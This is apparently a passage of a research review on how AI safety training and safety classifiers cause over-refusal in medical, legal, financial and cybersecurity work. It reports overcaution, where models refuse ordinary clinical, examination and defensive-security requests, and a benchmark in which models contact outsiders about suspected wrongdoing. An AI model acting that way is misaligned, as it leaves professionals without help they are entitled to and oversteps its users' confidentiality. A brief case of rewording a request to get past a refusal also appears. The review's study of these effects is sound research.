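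According to a judge model, the official model also softened or omitted explicit details in 12.3 per cent of its summaries, compared with 3.7 per cent for the copy. Judges often disagreed about what counted as softening, and any summary omits something. But the researchers read some of the summaries and found that the official model sometimes left out crucial details of the offence. A clerk who relied on such a summary could miss a fact that matters to the case.

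The two models differed in more than their refusals. The copy scored 7.1 points lower on a test of truthfulness, and harmful requests to it succeeded 55.5 per cent of the time, compared with 14.5 per cent for the official model. The passages were also extreme, so the official model would probably refuse less than 6.8 per cent of a court's everyday work.

Safety training may also make a model do things nobody asked for. *ToolAlignBench* (2026) gives models tools and a set of documents, some of which suggest wrongdoing in an organisation, and records how often the models contact outsiders. An official Gemma model did so in 43.4 per cent of cases, and a version modified to refuse less did so in 6.9 per cent. The same change reduced a Mistral model's rate from 27.5 to 0.3 per cent. Llama's rate rose slightly, from 17.5 to 18.4 per cent, so safety training cannot be the only source of this behaviour.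 In a law firm or a fraud department, contacting outsiders could breach confidentiality.

### Changing what safety training rewards

OpenAI ran a different kind of experiment that kept safety training but changed its target. Its earlier models learned to comply fully with requests they judged harmless and refuse those they judged harmful. This works poorly for *dual-use* requests, which can serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, August 2025) describes training that assesses the model's answer instead of the user's request. The model can answer in full, give general guidance without dangerous detail, or refuse with an explanation and alternatives.

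During reinforcement learning, each answer receives two scores between 0 and 1, and the training multiplies them:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Suppose a full answer to a risky question scores 0.9 for helpfulness but 0.2 for safety, which gives a reward of 0.18. A bare refusal might score 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1. General guidance that scores 0.6 and 1 earns 0.6, so training favours it over both. (The scores are invented.)

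Yuan and colleagues compared two models with the same design, general training and amount of safety training. They trained one on the refuse-or-comply rule and the other on safe-completions, then tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. On dual-use requests, the safe-completion model gave fewer unsafe answers, and its safe answers were slightly more helpful. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, it was as safe as the other model and about half a point more helpful on a four-point scale.

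Human reviewers compared the two models' answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53 per cent of cases and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30 per cent. They rated 90 per cent of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87 per cent of the refusal-trained model's. OpenAI's released models showed a similar pattern. GPT-5 scored 9 points higher on safety than the older o3 on dual-use requests, but those two models differ in many other ways.

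The experiment shows that some of the helpfulness lost in safety training came from the refuse-or-comply rule and was avoidable. It can't measure the total loss, because both models had safety training. The size of the gain is also less certain than its existence. The automated helpfulness scores cover only safe answers, so each model's average comes from a different set of answers. As part of this work, OpenAI also relaxed its policy on illicit behaviour to allow general information on subjects its models had previously refused to discuss, which may have contributed to the gain.

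A model that refuses less often is not always more helpful to professionals. Given a neutrally worded request for the electrical specifications needed to ignite fireworks from a distance, o3 calculated them. GPT-5 withheld the figures and suggested safety standards, manufacturers' data and a checklist for suppliers. A licensed fireworks technician would have found o3's answer more useful. OpenAI withholds such details deliberately, so this loss of help is not an off-target effect. But if the same caution spread to questions that didn't need it, counting refusals would not detect the loss.

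Later tests suggest that safe completions are hard to achieve. In *DUAL-Bench* (2025), which combines images and text, the GPT-5 family had the highest rate of safe completion, but the average was only 7.9 per cent. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 115 tasks, each written in harmless, dual-use and malicious versions. Unsafe answers scored 0, and safe ones scored between 0 and 1 for helpfulness. GPT-5.4 had the highest average, 0.56, but it had also generated the prompts, which may have raised its score.

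When a model answered both the harmless and the dual-use version of a task safely, the dual-use answer scored only 0.04 lower. Most of the lost points came from unsafe answers rather than excessive caution. General answers to the original question were often still unsafe. Answers that first turned the request into a safer task were much less likely to be unsafe, which gives developers a reason to prefer them, but a professional who needed the original task done may find the substitute useless.

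### Tests in medicine, law and finance

Apart from OpenAI's work, the paired comparisons used open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, which are weaker than the leading commercial ones. Their tasks were also artificial or extreme, such as requests worded to look harmful, small programs with planted flaws, and the most disturbing passages in court rulings. These comparisons can show that a loss occurs, but not how often a claims handler or a doctor would encounter it in ordinary work.

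A better test would give a model safety training and then measure its professional work. Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026) come close to this in *PolicyAlign*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow written safety policies for medicine, law and finance, and tested its knowledge of each field before and after. They compared ordinary fine-tuning on examples of safe responses with their own method, in which the model learns to respond as it would if given the policy.

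In finance, ordinary fine-tuning cut accuracy on the FinanceBench financial questions from 42.0 to 35.3 per cent and full compliance with harmless requests from 99.9 to 85.6 per cent. With Wu and colleagues' method, accuracy stayed at 42.0 per cent and compliance fell only to 99.3 per cent. In medicine, accuracy on the MedQA examination questions fell from 58.9 to 46.0 per cent with ordinary fine-tuning but only to 57.3 per cent with their method. The 46.0 figure may be a copying error, because it matches, to two decimal places, the general knowledge score of a different model that Wu and colleagues had fine-tuned for general rather than medical safety.

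The finance results show that safety training can reduce professional accuracy as well as increase refusals, and that the size of the drop in accuracy depends heavily on the training method. Because the policies were written for the professions, these results are not evidence that general chat safety training has unintended effects on professional work.

Researchers who can't retrain a commercial model can still compare its performance with and without a safety instruction. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) tested an instruction about whether there is enough evidence for a diagnosis. On 330 cases that contained all the necessary information, correct diagnoses fell from 80.3 to 50.3 per cent with the instruction, mainly because the models declined to give a diagnosis far more often. The fall was 2 percentage points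 for GPT-5.5, 7 for Claude Opus 4.8, 10 for Grok 4.3 and 58 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Deployers therefore can't assume that a safeguard with little effect on one model will have little effect on another. Safety training may also have different effects from a safety instruction.

No published study appears to have taken two otherwise identical models, trained a safety change for general chat into one of them, and compared the two on ordinary insurance, medical or legal work. For a leading commercial model, only the developer could run this comparison. OpenAI has already built a GPT-4o without safety training and a pair of models that differ only in their safety-training method, so it would mainly need claims files, clinical questions and contracts to test them on, and professionals to grade the answers.

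## Tests of refusals on medical questions

Outsiders cannot retrain a commercial model, but they can ask it a fixed set of questions and count the refusals. Medicine has many such sets, from licensing examinations to collections of web searches. Two research groups used them to test Claude Fable 5 after its release in June 2026, and both mainly measured refusals by the model's safety classifiers. Of the other medical tests, one also recorded refusals by classifiers, and most could not show whether a refusal came from a classifier or from safety training.

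### Consumer health questions in June 2026

Fable 5 was at first available to the public for four days, from June 9 to 12. During that time, Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues typed 500 questions into Claude's web interface, each in a new conversation (*Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions*, 2026). The questions came from HealthSearchQA, a set of 3,173 health questions that people ask search engines, such as "Can a heart failure be cured?" Two reviewers noted whether Claude announced a switch to its fallback model, Opus 4.8, and a third settled their 26 disagreements.

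The classifier sent 243 questions (48.6 per cent) to the fallback model before any answer appeared. Fable 5 began to answer the other 257, but a safety interruption cut off 21 of those answers. Fable 5 completed its answers to the remaining 236 questions (47.2 per cent of the total).

The rate varied widely with the subject and the type of question. The table shows some of the groups.

| Grouped by | Questions about | Number | Sent to fallback |
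|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Cancer | 36 | 88.9% |
| Subject | Reproduction and pregnancy | 29 | 79.3% |
| Subject | Infectious disease | 50 | 68.0% |
| Subject | Other or general health | 223 | 42.6% |
| Subject | Ear, nose, throat and eyes | 33 | 27.3% |
| Subject | Mental health | 19 | 26.3% |
| Type | Prognosis or severity | 160 | 63.1% |
| Type | What a condition is | 276 | 49.6% |
| Type | Diagnosis or treatment | 55 | 1.8% |

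Some groups are too small to rank. The true rate for mental health, for example, could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 49 per cent. But the overall differences between groups are much too large to be due to chance.

The classifier rerouted 47 of the 54 questions that contained "cured", 21 of the 22 that contained "survive" and all ten that contained "spread". It rarely or never rerouted questions that contained "pain" or "stop". Fable 5 answered "Can high blood pressure cause blue lips?" in full, but the classifier sent the same question about low blood pressure to the fallback model.

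This looks like a reaction to vocabulary, but the audit does not prove it. People who ask about treatment tend to write "How can I stop..." and often leave out the name of the disease, so the wording changes along with the subject. Separating the two would require submitting several wordings of the same question, and Adiniaev and colleagues submitted each question only once, in its original wording.

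The sample was also not random, because the researchers took the first 500 questions in alphabetical order. A question's opening words often determine its type, so some types were over-represented. Questions about prognosis or severity made up 32 per cent of the sample but 13.4 per cent of the full set, while questions about what a condition is made up 55.2 per cent of the sample and 71.6 per cent of the full set. The fallback rate was 48.8 per cent when the researchers reweighted the results to match the full set's mix of question types, and 47.5 per cent when they matched its mix of subjects, so the alphabetical order does not explain the high figure.

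Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, was given the same 500 questions on June 14 and declined 95 of them (19 per cent). These were mostly not the questions that Claude had rerouted. Gemini declined 10.3 per cent of the questions that Claude had rerouted and 27.2 per cent of the rest, so only 25 questions were both rerouted by Claude and declined by Gemini. A hospital that switched models to avoid having some questions blocked could therefore find that the new model blocked others.

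The figures of 48.6 and 19 per cent cannot be used to rank the two models, because users got no answer when Gemini declined a question, while Opus 4.8 may have answered well the questions that Claude rerouted to it. The researchers did not record whether it did. They also did not have anyone check independently that every question was harmless, although ordinary health searches are unlikely to contain many dangerous ones.

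### A rate per question and a rate per session

Anthropic had said that fallback affects fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. Adiniaev and colleagues cite this figure alongside their own 48.6 per cent but warn that the two are not directly comparable. Anthropic's figure covers all kinds of sessions, including programming and office work, while theirs covers single questions in a field full of biological terms.

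Both figures can be right, because the overall rate can be low even when the rate in one field is high. For example, if 5 per cent of sessions consisted of a single health question, and a fallback occurred in 48.6 per cent of those sessions and 1 per cent of all others, the overall rate would be 3.4 per cent.

The gap is more likely to come from the mix of subjects than from counting sessions instead of questions. A session with several questions has several chances to trigger the classifier, so the rate per session should, if anything, be higher than the rate per question. A clinic can't use the 5 per cent figure to predict how many of its own questions will be rerouted.

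### Eight biomedical benchmarks

*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* covers questions closer to professional medicine. The researchers sent nearly 7,000 questions from eight benchmarks to Fable 5, the older Claude models Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's GPT-5. They used the API, which lets other software call a model. They probably tested the version of Fable 5 that Anthropic released on July 1, which had an extra classifier.

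Fable 5 refused 1,945 questions across six of the eight benchmarks. The table shows the four that use only text. For RareBench, accuracy means that the model's first diagnosis was correct.

| Benchmark | Fable 5 refused | Raw accuracy | Answered-only accuracy | Raw accuracy of the other three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (licensing examination) | 17.4% | 79.7% | 96.6% | 94.3–96.0% |
| PubMedQA (research abstracts) | 20.0% | 65.0% | 81.3% | 71.7–76.6% |
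| MedXpertQA (specialist examination) | 12.4% | 57.7% | 66.1% | 50.5–54.6% |
| RareBench (rare diseases) | 99.4% | 0.4% | 4 of 6 answers | 20.9–27.7% |

On MedQA, Fable 5 ranks last by about 15 points if refusals count as wrong answers, and first if they are excluded. Most of the questions it missed there were easy for the other models, so the higher figure is probably fair. This is less certain for PubMedQA and MedXpertQA, where only 34.6 per cent and 13.0 per cent, respectively, of the questions Fable 5 missed were answered correctly by all three other models. Some of the refused questions may have been hard, and excluding those would inflate Fable 5's accuracy.

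On the benchmarks with images, Fable 5 refused 41.5 per cent of questions about tissue samples and 8.0 per cent of MedXpertQA's image questions, the lowest rate among the six. It refused none of the questions in two radiology sets.

The MedQA refusals were mainly on basic science. Questions from the first step of the US licensing examination, which covers subjects such as physiology and pharmacology, made up 92.3 per cent of the refusals but only 45.1 per cent of the questions that Fable 5 answered. Fable 5 therefore refused about 30 per cent of the basic science questions and about 3 per cent of the clinical ones. The consumer audit is consistent with this pattern, since nearly all its questions about diagnosis and treatment were answered. Such refusals might therefore affect a pharmacology lecturer more than a doctor on a ward.

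RareBench does not fit this pattern. Each of its questions lists a patient's symptoms and asks for the ten most likely diagnoses, which is ordinary clinical work, yet Fable 5 refused 1,115 of 1,122. The other three models refused none. The researchers suspected that the prompt's opening, which described the model as a clinical decision support system, might have caused the refusals. When they removed it and sent the 1,115 questions again, Fable 5 still refused 1,011.

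The source of a case was a better guide to whether Fable 5 would refuse it. In the rerun, Fable 5 refused 99.7 per cent of cases from a collection made up largely of severe inherited metabolic disorders in children, such as phenylketonuria. It refused 48.8 per cent of cases from a smaller collection, and nearly all those it answered were autoimmune diseases in adults. The paper gives these rates for the original prompt, but they match the rerun's total of 1,011 refusals. Even so, Fable 5 answered two cases of Marfan syndrome from a third collection and refused another with the same diagnosis. The researchers found no single explanation for the refusals on RareBench and MedQA.

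Every RareBench refusal carried the API's refusal marker and contained no text, so the refusals came from a classifier rather than the model's training. The paper could not establish which classifier was responsible, but notes that if it was the one for biology, it was blocking material far from the weapons-related work that Anthropic had described. Anthropic's documentation lists a field that names the policy area behind a refusal, so anyone who repeats the test could check which classifier was involved.

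### Why the API returned refusals instead of fallback answers

Based on Anthropic's release documentation, the researchers expected Opus 4.8 to take over the refused questions. They found no sign of this in 1,945 cases and concluded that the refusals did not match the documented mechanism.

A simpler explanation is that the paper's requests may not have set up fallback. Anthropic's help page says that customers who use the API have to do this themselves, and the paper's account of its requests mentions no such setting. Anthropic's earlier instructions, which carry a June 2026 version label, already tell developers to name a fallback model in the request. Inspect, the evaluation software from the British government's AI Security Institute, also leaves it to the tester to name the fallback models. A published score for Fable 5 can therefore depend heavily on a setting that readers may not be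 told about.

Fable 5 missed 258 MedQA questions, refusing 222 and answering 36 wrongly. Opus 4.8 answered at least 215 of the same 258 correctly. Even if those 215 include all 36 that Fable 5 answered wrongly, at least 179 are questions that Fable 5 refused. Sending the refused questions to Opus 4.8 would therefore have raised accuracy from 79.7 per cent to at least 93.8 per cent.

Falling back to Opus 4.8 would have reduced accuracy more on harder tasks. On the specialist examination, Opus 4.8 scored 52.7 per cent, while Fable 5 scored 66.1 per cent on the questions it answered. On RareBench, Opus 4.8 ranked the correct disease first in 27.4 per cent of cases, a modest result but far more useful than a refusal.

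### Tests that found few refusals

Several other medical tests recorded hardly any refusals. *HealMed* (2026) is a set of 1,000 medical questions and tasks in each of nine languages, with translations that medical experts checked and corrected. The researchers counted refusals in 3,600 answers to open-ended questions from each of four OpenAI and Google models. GPT-4o refused 0.44 per cent, GPT-5.4 0.06 per cent, o4-mini 0.03 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash none. GPT-4o's refusals were mostly in Swahili (1.5 per cent) and Zulu (2.0 per cent), so a very low average can hide differences between languages. The researchers also tested two Claude models on multiple-choice questions but did not measure their refusals.

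*HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on the 610 conversations about mental health in HealthBench, an OpenAI test that scores answers against criteria written by doctors. Eighteen models refused none of them. Claude Opus 5 refused ten (1.6 per cent), and Fable 5 refused three (0.5 per cent). The refusals carried the API's marker, so they too came from classifiers.

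These refusals were few, but many affected professional work. Six of Opus 5's ten refusals were in conversations where the user was a clinician or was doing a clinician's job. These requests included a summary of a therapy session with a new mother, a reply to a patient about side effects of an ADHD medicine, and grammar corrections to a note about memory loss. All three of Fable 5's refusals concerned Alzheimer's disease or similar conditions, and one of the users was a geriatric psychiatrist asking about a new protein marker.

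The refusals barely affected the overall scores. When Flathers and colleagues left out the refusals, Opus 5's score rose from 0.620 to 0.631 and Fable 5's from 0.591 to 0.594. Someone comparing the models by score alone would not notice that one of them had refused to help with a psychiatrist's paperwork.

The researchers also encountered a safeguard while building the test. They used Opus 4.8 to sort all 5,000 HealthBench conversations by subject, but it repeatedly refused to sort one about preventive treatment during an anthrax outbreak in rural Mongolia, so they had to sort that one by hand.

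A lack of refusals can be a bad sign. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models summaries of real clinical trials and asked which treatment worked better. The researchers had replaced the real treatment with a made-up word, an unrelated medicine, an object such as a bowling ball, or a toxic substance such as mustard gas. No model refused any question for safety reasons. The models mostly accepted the evidence and answered confidently, even when it favoured heroin. GPT-5-mini, which the researchers also used to make the replacements, refused three times to write the toxic versions but never refused to answer questions based on them.

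Adiniaev and colleagues cite a test of medical misinformation in which one model never accepted a false claim, but only because it refused nearly everything. A test that measures refusal rates therefore also needs to measure answer quality.

### Why the results differ

Fable 5 refused between 12.4 and 99.4 per cent of the questions on the four text benchmarks, while GPT-5, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 refused at most 0.4 per cent of the same questions. Anthropic's list of models with refusing classifiers includes Fable 5 but not Opus 4.6 or Opus 4.8. The classifiers are therefore the most likely cause of the difference, but nobody outside Anthropic could switch them off and repeat the test to check.

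The fallback rate also depends on the subject of the question. In the June audit, mental health had the lowest rate of all the larger groups, at 26.3 per cent. This fits the low rate that Flathers and colleagues found, but theirs was 0.5 per cent, and the small number of questions in June can't account for the whole gap. The June audit used short questions on the website, while Flathers and colleagues sent longer conversations through the API. Anthropic also added a classifier in July and updated the biology one in August, so results can differ with the date of the test. Nobody can say how much each of these differences contributed.

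The studies also counted different things. *HealMed* counted a refusal only when the model explicitly declined and gave no useful information, so vague answers did not count as refusals. Adiniaev and colleagues counted every rerouted question, even if the user then got a good reply from Opus 4.8. If they had counted only users who got no answer, their figure might have been close to zero.

Some refusals do not come from these classifiers. In a test that Adiniaev and colleagues cite, an earlier model declined 102 of 250 questions based on images from neurosurgery examinations, while another model attempted them all. Chang, Srivathsa and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating anti-LGBTQIA+ medical bias in large language models*, tested four models from May 2024. Claude 3 Haiku refused 3 of 21 prompts that mentioned a gay, transgender or similar identity and none of the 17 that did not. The difference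 is small enough that it could be chance, but a larger test would be worthwhile because such refusals would disadvantage one group of patients. In most of the study's refusals, the model said it could not give medical advice, which suggests that the refusals came from training or built-in instructions.

Safety training may also lower accuracy without causing refusals, and the refusal counts above would not detect this. According to *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5*, an early study of GPT-4 on medical examinations found that safety training had lowered the model's score by three to five percentage points compared with its base version.

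### Wrong labels in cancer care

A molecular tumour board is a group of specialists who study the genetic changes in a patient's cancer and recommend a treatment. In *OpenMTB-Audit*, Ashrafi, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could check such recommendations. They wrote 500 fictional lung cancer cases, each with a proposed drug, and asked the models to give each proposal one of four labels: supported, partially supported, unsupported or insufficient information.

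The losses came in the 60 cases where the correct label was "partially supported". In these, the drug suited the tumour's mutation, but a doctor needed to review the plan because the patient was very frail or had already had many treatments. Ashrafi and colleagues tested GPT-4o and a smaller version of it, each with four kinds of prompt. The models answered every time but missed the correct label in 83.3 to 100 per cent of these cases, although the instructions defined it.

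Ashrafi and colleagues call this "clinical over-refusal", but only some of the errors were overcautious. The most accurate set-up labelled 29 of the 60 cases unsupported, which could lead a hospital to drop a suitable drug. It labelled the other 31 supported, which could lead a hospital to give a frail patient the drug without the necessary review. The study also didn't test versions of the models without safety training, so poor judgement of borderline cases could explain the errors just as well.

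The same set-up had a summary safety score of 90.1 out of 100, which hid the problem. The score was high partly because it gave full credit for any label other than "supported" in these 60 cases, so a model could reject a valid treatment without losing points. A quarter of the set-up's "unsupported" labels were wrong.

The correct labels are debatable. Two oncologists reviewed 50 of the cases. One agreed with every label and the other with only 34, mostly because the second was willing to judge cases with missing information. But the second still recognised eight of the ten partially supported cases, so disagreement among experts does not justify a model's failure to recognise any of them.

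Ashrafi and colleagues also wrote a program that applies fixed rules without a language model, and it missed only 4 of the 60. They designed both the rules and the test, so the result shows that software can keep the category separate, but not how well the program would work in a hospital.

### Refusals by robot attendants

In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) had 72 models direct a simulated robot in a patient's room. They wrote 270 harmful instructions, such as to ignore an emergency alarm or give one patient another's medicine. GPT-5.4 then rewrote each one as a harmless instruction of similar length and structure. Comparing responses to the two sets can show whether a model avoids harm by refusing everything.

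On average, the models followed 54.4 per cent of the harmful instructions and refused 11.9 per cent of the harmless ones. Most models refused fewer than 10 per cent of the harmless instructions, but Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash 46.3 per cent. A robot that refused a third of harmless instructions would be of little use to a nurse. GPT-5.4 also judged the responses, and human spot-checks covered only 45 responses to harmful instructions, so the exact rates are less certain than the large differences between models.

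Across all 72 models, those that complied with fewer harmful requests did not refuse more harmless instructions, but among models from the same company, they did. The correlation between harmful compliance and refusal of harmless instructions was −0.89 among seven Claude models and −0.82 among seven Gemini models (−1 would mean that one always fell as the other rose). Seven models is a small sample, but this pattern would be expected if a developer changed how readily its models refuse from one version to the next. The pattern can disappear when all the models are pooled because some developers' models are better at both tasks.

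The study does not separate safety training from other safeguards in the commercial models. The open models ran on the researchers' computers, so their refusals came from training and the prompt. One open model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, had the highest refusal rate of all the models, at 57.0 per cent.

Nakao and Takemoto also tested 17 of the least safe models with a safety instruction, a reminder to be responsible. On average, harmful compliance fell only from 90.1 to 84.6 per cent. Refusals of harmless instructions changed little for most models, but rose from 7.0 to 96.3 per cent for MedGemma 4B, a small medical model. A deployer that added a similar line to its own instructions could make a working product useless, even if the provider changed nothing.

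### Tests that grade degrees of caution

Many medical requests call for something between a full answer and a refusal. *CARES* (Jiang and Zeng, 2025) contains more than 18,000 medical prompts at four levels of harm and in four styles: direct, indirect, disguised and role-play. It labels each response as accept, caution or refuse. The caution label separates warnings from refusals, which a simple count of refusals cannot do. The paper reports that many leading models comply with harmful requests that are subtly reworded and refuse safe ones that are phrased unusually.

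According to Ashrafi and colleagues, *Health-ORSC-Bench* (Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends this work to dual-use health questions. It measures safe completion as well as over-refusal, so a model can get credit for a useful answer that leaves out the dangerous details. Both benchmarks consist of prompts written or chosen to test the limits of safety. They are suited to comparing models, but their refusal rates would be a poor guide to how often models refuse a clinic's ordinary questions.

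### What an effect on patients would take to prove

None of these studies followed patients. Adiniaev and colleagues did not observe what people did after a question was rerouted to another model or an answer broke off. A patient might have read a good answer from the other model, called a doctor, found a worse website or given up. The researchers consider a broken-off answer more worrying than a rerouted question, because the reader gets part of the information without the qualification that usually follows. Their concern is reasonable, but nobody has measured the harm.

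For professionals, the harm also depends on what other help is available. A doctor who gets a refusal on a rare disease can consult a colleague or another model and may lose only a few minutes. But if software silently labels a suitable drug unsupported, a doctor who relies on it may never consider the drug. Audits record refusals far more reliably than wrong labels, although the wrong labels could well do more damage.

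To measure effects on patients, a hospital would have to record what its staff asked, what response they received and what they did next, and then compare patients' treatment with and without the safeguard. These records would also contain the real mix of questions, which benchmarks lack. Without that mix, a rate of 48.6 per cent on web searches or 99.4 per cent on rare diseases can't be turned into a number of blocked questions per week.

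Audits are better suited to detecting change. Sending the same questions in the same way after each update would show whether a safeguard now blocked more cancer questions, even if nobody knew how often real patients asked them. Adiniaev and colleagues published each question with its result, so other researchers can repeat the June test on the current version.

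## Tests of refusals on security and legal work

Security staff and criminal lawyers, like doctors, often send requests that resemble harmful ones. To avoid a refusal, they may state their profession or say they have permission to do the work. Several studies in 2026 tested whether this helps, and some found that it made refusals more likely.

### Requests from a cyber defence competition

In the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, teams of American students defend working computer systems against professional attackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, March 2026) analysed 2,390 conversations from the competition, each consisting of one request to an AI model and one answer. All the requests were for legitimate defence.

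Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5 per cent of requests, GPT-4o refused 10.2 per cent and Llama 3.3 refused 6.6 per cent. Together they refused 291 requests, or 12.2 per cent. All three models date from 2024, so these rates do not show how often current products refuse. The researchers identified refusals by the wording of the answers, so they were probably measuring the effects of safety training rather than of separate classifiers, but they did not test this.

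| Task | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (making a system's settings more secure) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

Campbell and colleagues also listed eleven words associated with attacks, including "exploit", "payload" and "shell". The models refused 30.5 per cent of requests that contained one of these words and 11.2 per cent of the rest.

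Students sometimes said that they were on the defending "blue team" or that their work was authorised. The models refused 21.8 per cent of requests with such a claim and 11.6 per cent of those without one. Students may have been more likely to explain themselves when they asked for something risky, which could also explain the difference. The researchers therefore had a model rewrite the requests to remove the claim and keep the technical content, and the refusal rate fell to 13.7 per cent.

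For a competition try-out, one student wanted a program that would test default passwords on every web application on a network. Llama refused, but it answered in full when the rewritten request described the purpose as a "challenge" to improve the team's skills.

### Why embeddings predicted refusals better than keywords

Campbell and colleagues then tried to predict which requests the models would refuse. They scored each method by its AUC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen refused request as more likely to be refused than a randomly chosen answered one. Random guessing scores 0.5. Predictions from attack words and authorisation signals together scored 0.572, while predictions from embeddings, which capture a text's meaning, scored 0.827.

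Keywords predicted refusals poorly mainly because they were rare. Based on the published rates, about 118 requests contained an attack word, and the models refused 36 of them. The other 255 refusals, almost nine in ten, were of requests that contained none of the eleven words, such as the one for the password program. An embedding can place that request near others about breaking into accounts, whatever words the student uses.

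Refused requests also tended to have similar embeddings. Among the ten nearest neighbours of a refused request, 32.7 per cent were also refused, compared with 12.3 per cent for an answered request. This fits the theory that models refuse requests that resemble harmful training examples. However, the researchers did not measure how close the requests were to any harmful examples, and embeddings also capture a request's subject and style.

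### How far to trust the competition results

The researchers detected refusals by searching for set phrases, including "potentially malicious" and "could be used for", so an answer that correctly describes a suspicious file as potentially malicious would count as a refusal. Three of them checked 200 answers by hand and found refusals in 35 per cent, while the phrase search found them in 50 per cent. The two methods agreed on 80 per cent of the answers, so the search wrongly flagged about 35 answers and missed about five refusals.

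Campbell and colleagues conclude that their rates are upper bounds, but the overall rate may be about right. The search flagged only 12.2 per cent of all answers, so the 200 answers must have included a much higher share of refusals than the full set. If the same error rates hold for the full set, it would contain about 100 false alarms and about 100 missed refusals, which would cancel out. The errors are less likely to cancel out in comparisons between tasks, or between requests with and without attack words. Phrases such as "potentially malicious" should appear most often in answers about malware and attack techniques, and the resulting false alarms would exaggerate the differences.

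The study also counts "degraded assistance", meaning generic guidance that avoids practical detail, as refusal, so the 12.2 per cent includes vague answers as well as outright refusals. It probably misses many vague answers, since they need not contain any of the phrases.

Some of the groups are very small. Campbell and colleagues report their highest refusal rate, 50 per cent, for requests that combined an attack word with an authorisation signal. The other rates imply that this group had about ten requests, of which the models refused five. The researchers don't give the number of requests for each task, but the 43.8 per cent refusal rate for system hardening would match 7 refusals out of 16.

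The authorisation result has two further problems. The list of signals included "defender", so a question about Windows Defender, Microsoft's antivirus program, would count as a claim of authority. The rewriting experiment may also have been biased towards finding a fall in refusals. Campbell and colleagues write that they rephrased "refused prompts". If they sent only those prompts again, the refusal rate could not rise, and it could fall by chance because models often answer the same request differently on a second attempt. Sending the refused prompts again unchanged would have shown how much of the fall, about ten requests in total, was due to chance.

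The authors work for Scale AI, which sells training data and evaluation services to AI developers and could benefit from their recommendation that developers test for wrongful refusals. However, the article describes the methods in enough detail for others to criticise them. The difference between requests with and without attack words is too large to be chance, even if the phrase search exaggerates it. The evidence that claims of authority cause refusals is weaker.

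### The same security task in different words

In *Beyond Refusal*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of wording more directly by keeping the task the same. They asked Google's Gemma 4 to repair 59 known flaws in Java programs, wording each request in three ways. One version used neutral language about code review, another added that the user had permission to inspect the code for a security audit, and the third used professional security terms.

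The official model produced a usable patch for 32 of the 59 flaws with the neutral wording, 13 with the authorisation and 8 with the security terms. A copy altered to refuse less produced 40 with the neutral wording and an average of about 40 with the other two versions. The researchers ran both models on their own equipment without outside filters, so no classifier was involved. Since the copy's results did not fall when the wording changed, the official model's drop probably came from its safety training.

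"Usable" here means only that the answer contained a patch in a readable form. The official model fully repaired only two flaws, both with the neutral wording, while the copy made six full repairs across all three wordings. The authorised wording also mentioned a security review, so the drop from 32 to 13 may be partly due to vocabulary.

In another test, Li and colleagues asked the models to classify flaws in code, varying the authorisation and the vocabulary separately. When the code was the same but the wording was more technical, the official model changed its classification in 28 to 33 per cent of cases. The altered copy did so in about 29 per cent, so safety training was probably not the main reason. A security team could still get a different label for the same flaw by describing the task differently.

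### Current models in late 2026

*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, November 2026) reports results for ten recent models, seven of them closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The models were given three tasks for each of 430 known vulnerabilities: find and explain the flaw in the source code, write a proof of concept (a minimal demonstration that the flaw is real), and write a working attack.

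Three security experts rated how much each proof of concept would help an attacker. The researchers counted the 157 less dangerous ones and all 430 explanations as safe, which made 587 safe requests and left 703 risky ones. Five of the closed models refused all the risky requests but also 28 to 62 per cent of the safe ones. The three open models refused almost nothing, safe or risky.

All five strict models refused every request for a proof of concept, however harmless, but they differed in how often they would explain a flaw. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra refused 5 of the 430 requests for an explanation, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 refused about 209, based on the reported rates. Explaining flaws is part of any security review, so this difference matters more to most security teams than the overall refusal rate.

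Of the closed models' 5,614 refusals, 99.5 per cent came from the providers' classifiers, which either triggered a block or a switch to a fallback model. Saebo and colleagues stopped the test as soon as a fallback occurred and counted it as a refusal, although some users of Opus 5.5 would have received an answer from the older Opus 5.

When a classifier steps in immediately, testers also can't see what the model itself would have done. But some blocks came later. Opus 4.8 processed an average of about 247,000 tokens (pieces of text) before a filter stopped it. In 12 cases, Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Terra produced a working demonstration or attack before being blocked, so the model's training had not stopped it.

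The line between safe and risky requests is debatable. Pairs of experts gave a request the same rating in 52.5 per cent of cases and agreed on whether it was safe or risky in 82.4 per cent. A provider may also have decided to block all proofs of concept from people whose identity it has not checked, in which case many of these refusals are part of its safety margin. But Opus 4.8 refused 93.0 per cent of the less dangerous proofs of concept and only 75.8 per cent of the more dangerous ones, so the classifiers did not simply become stricter as the danger increased.

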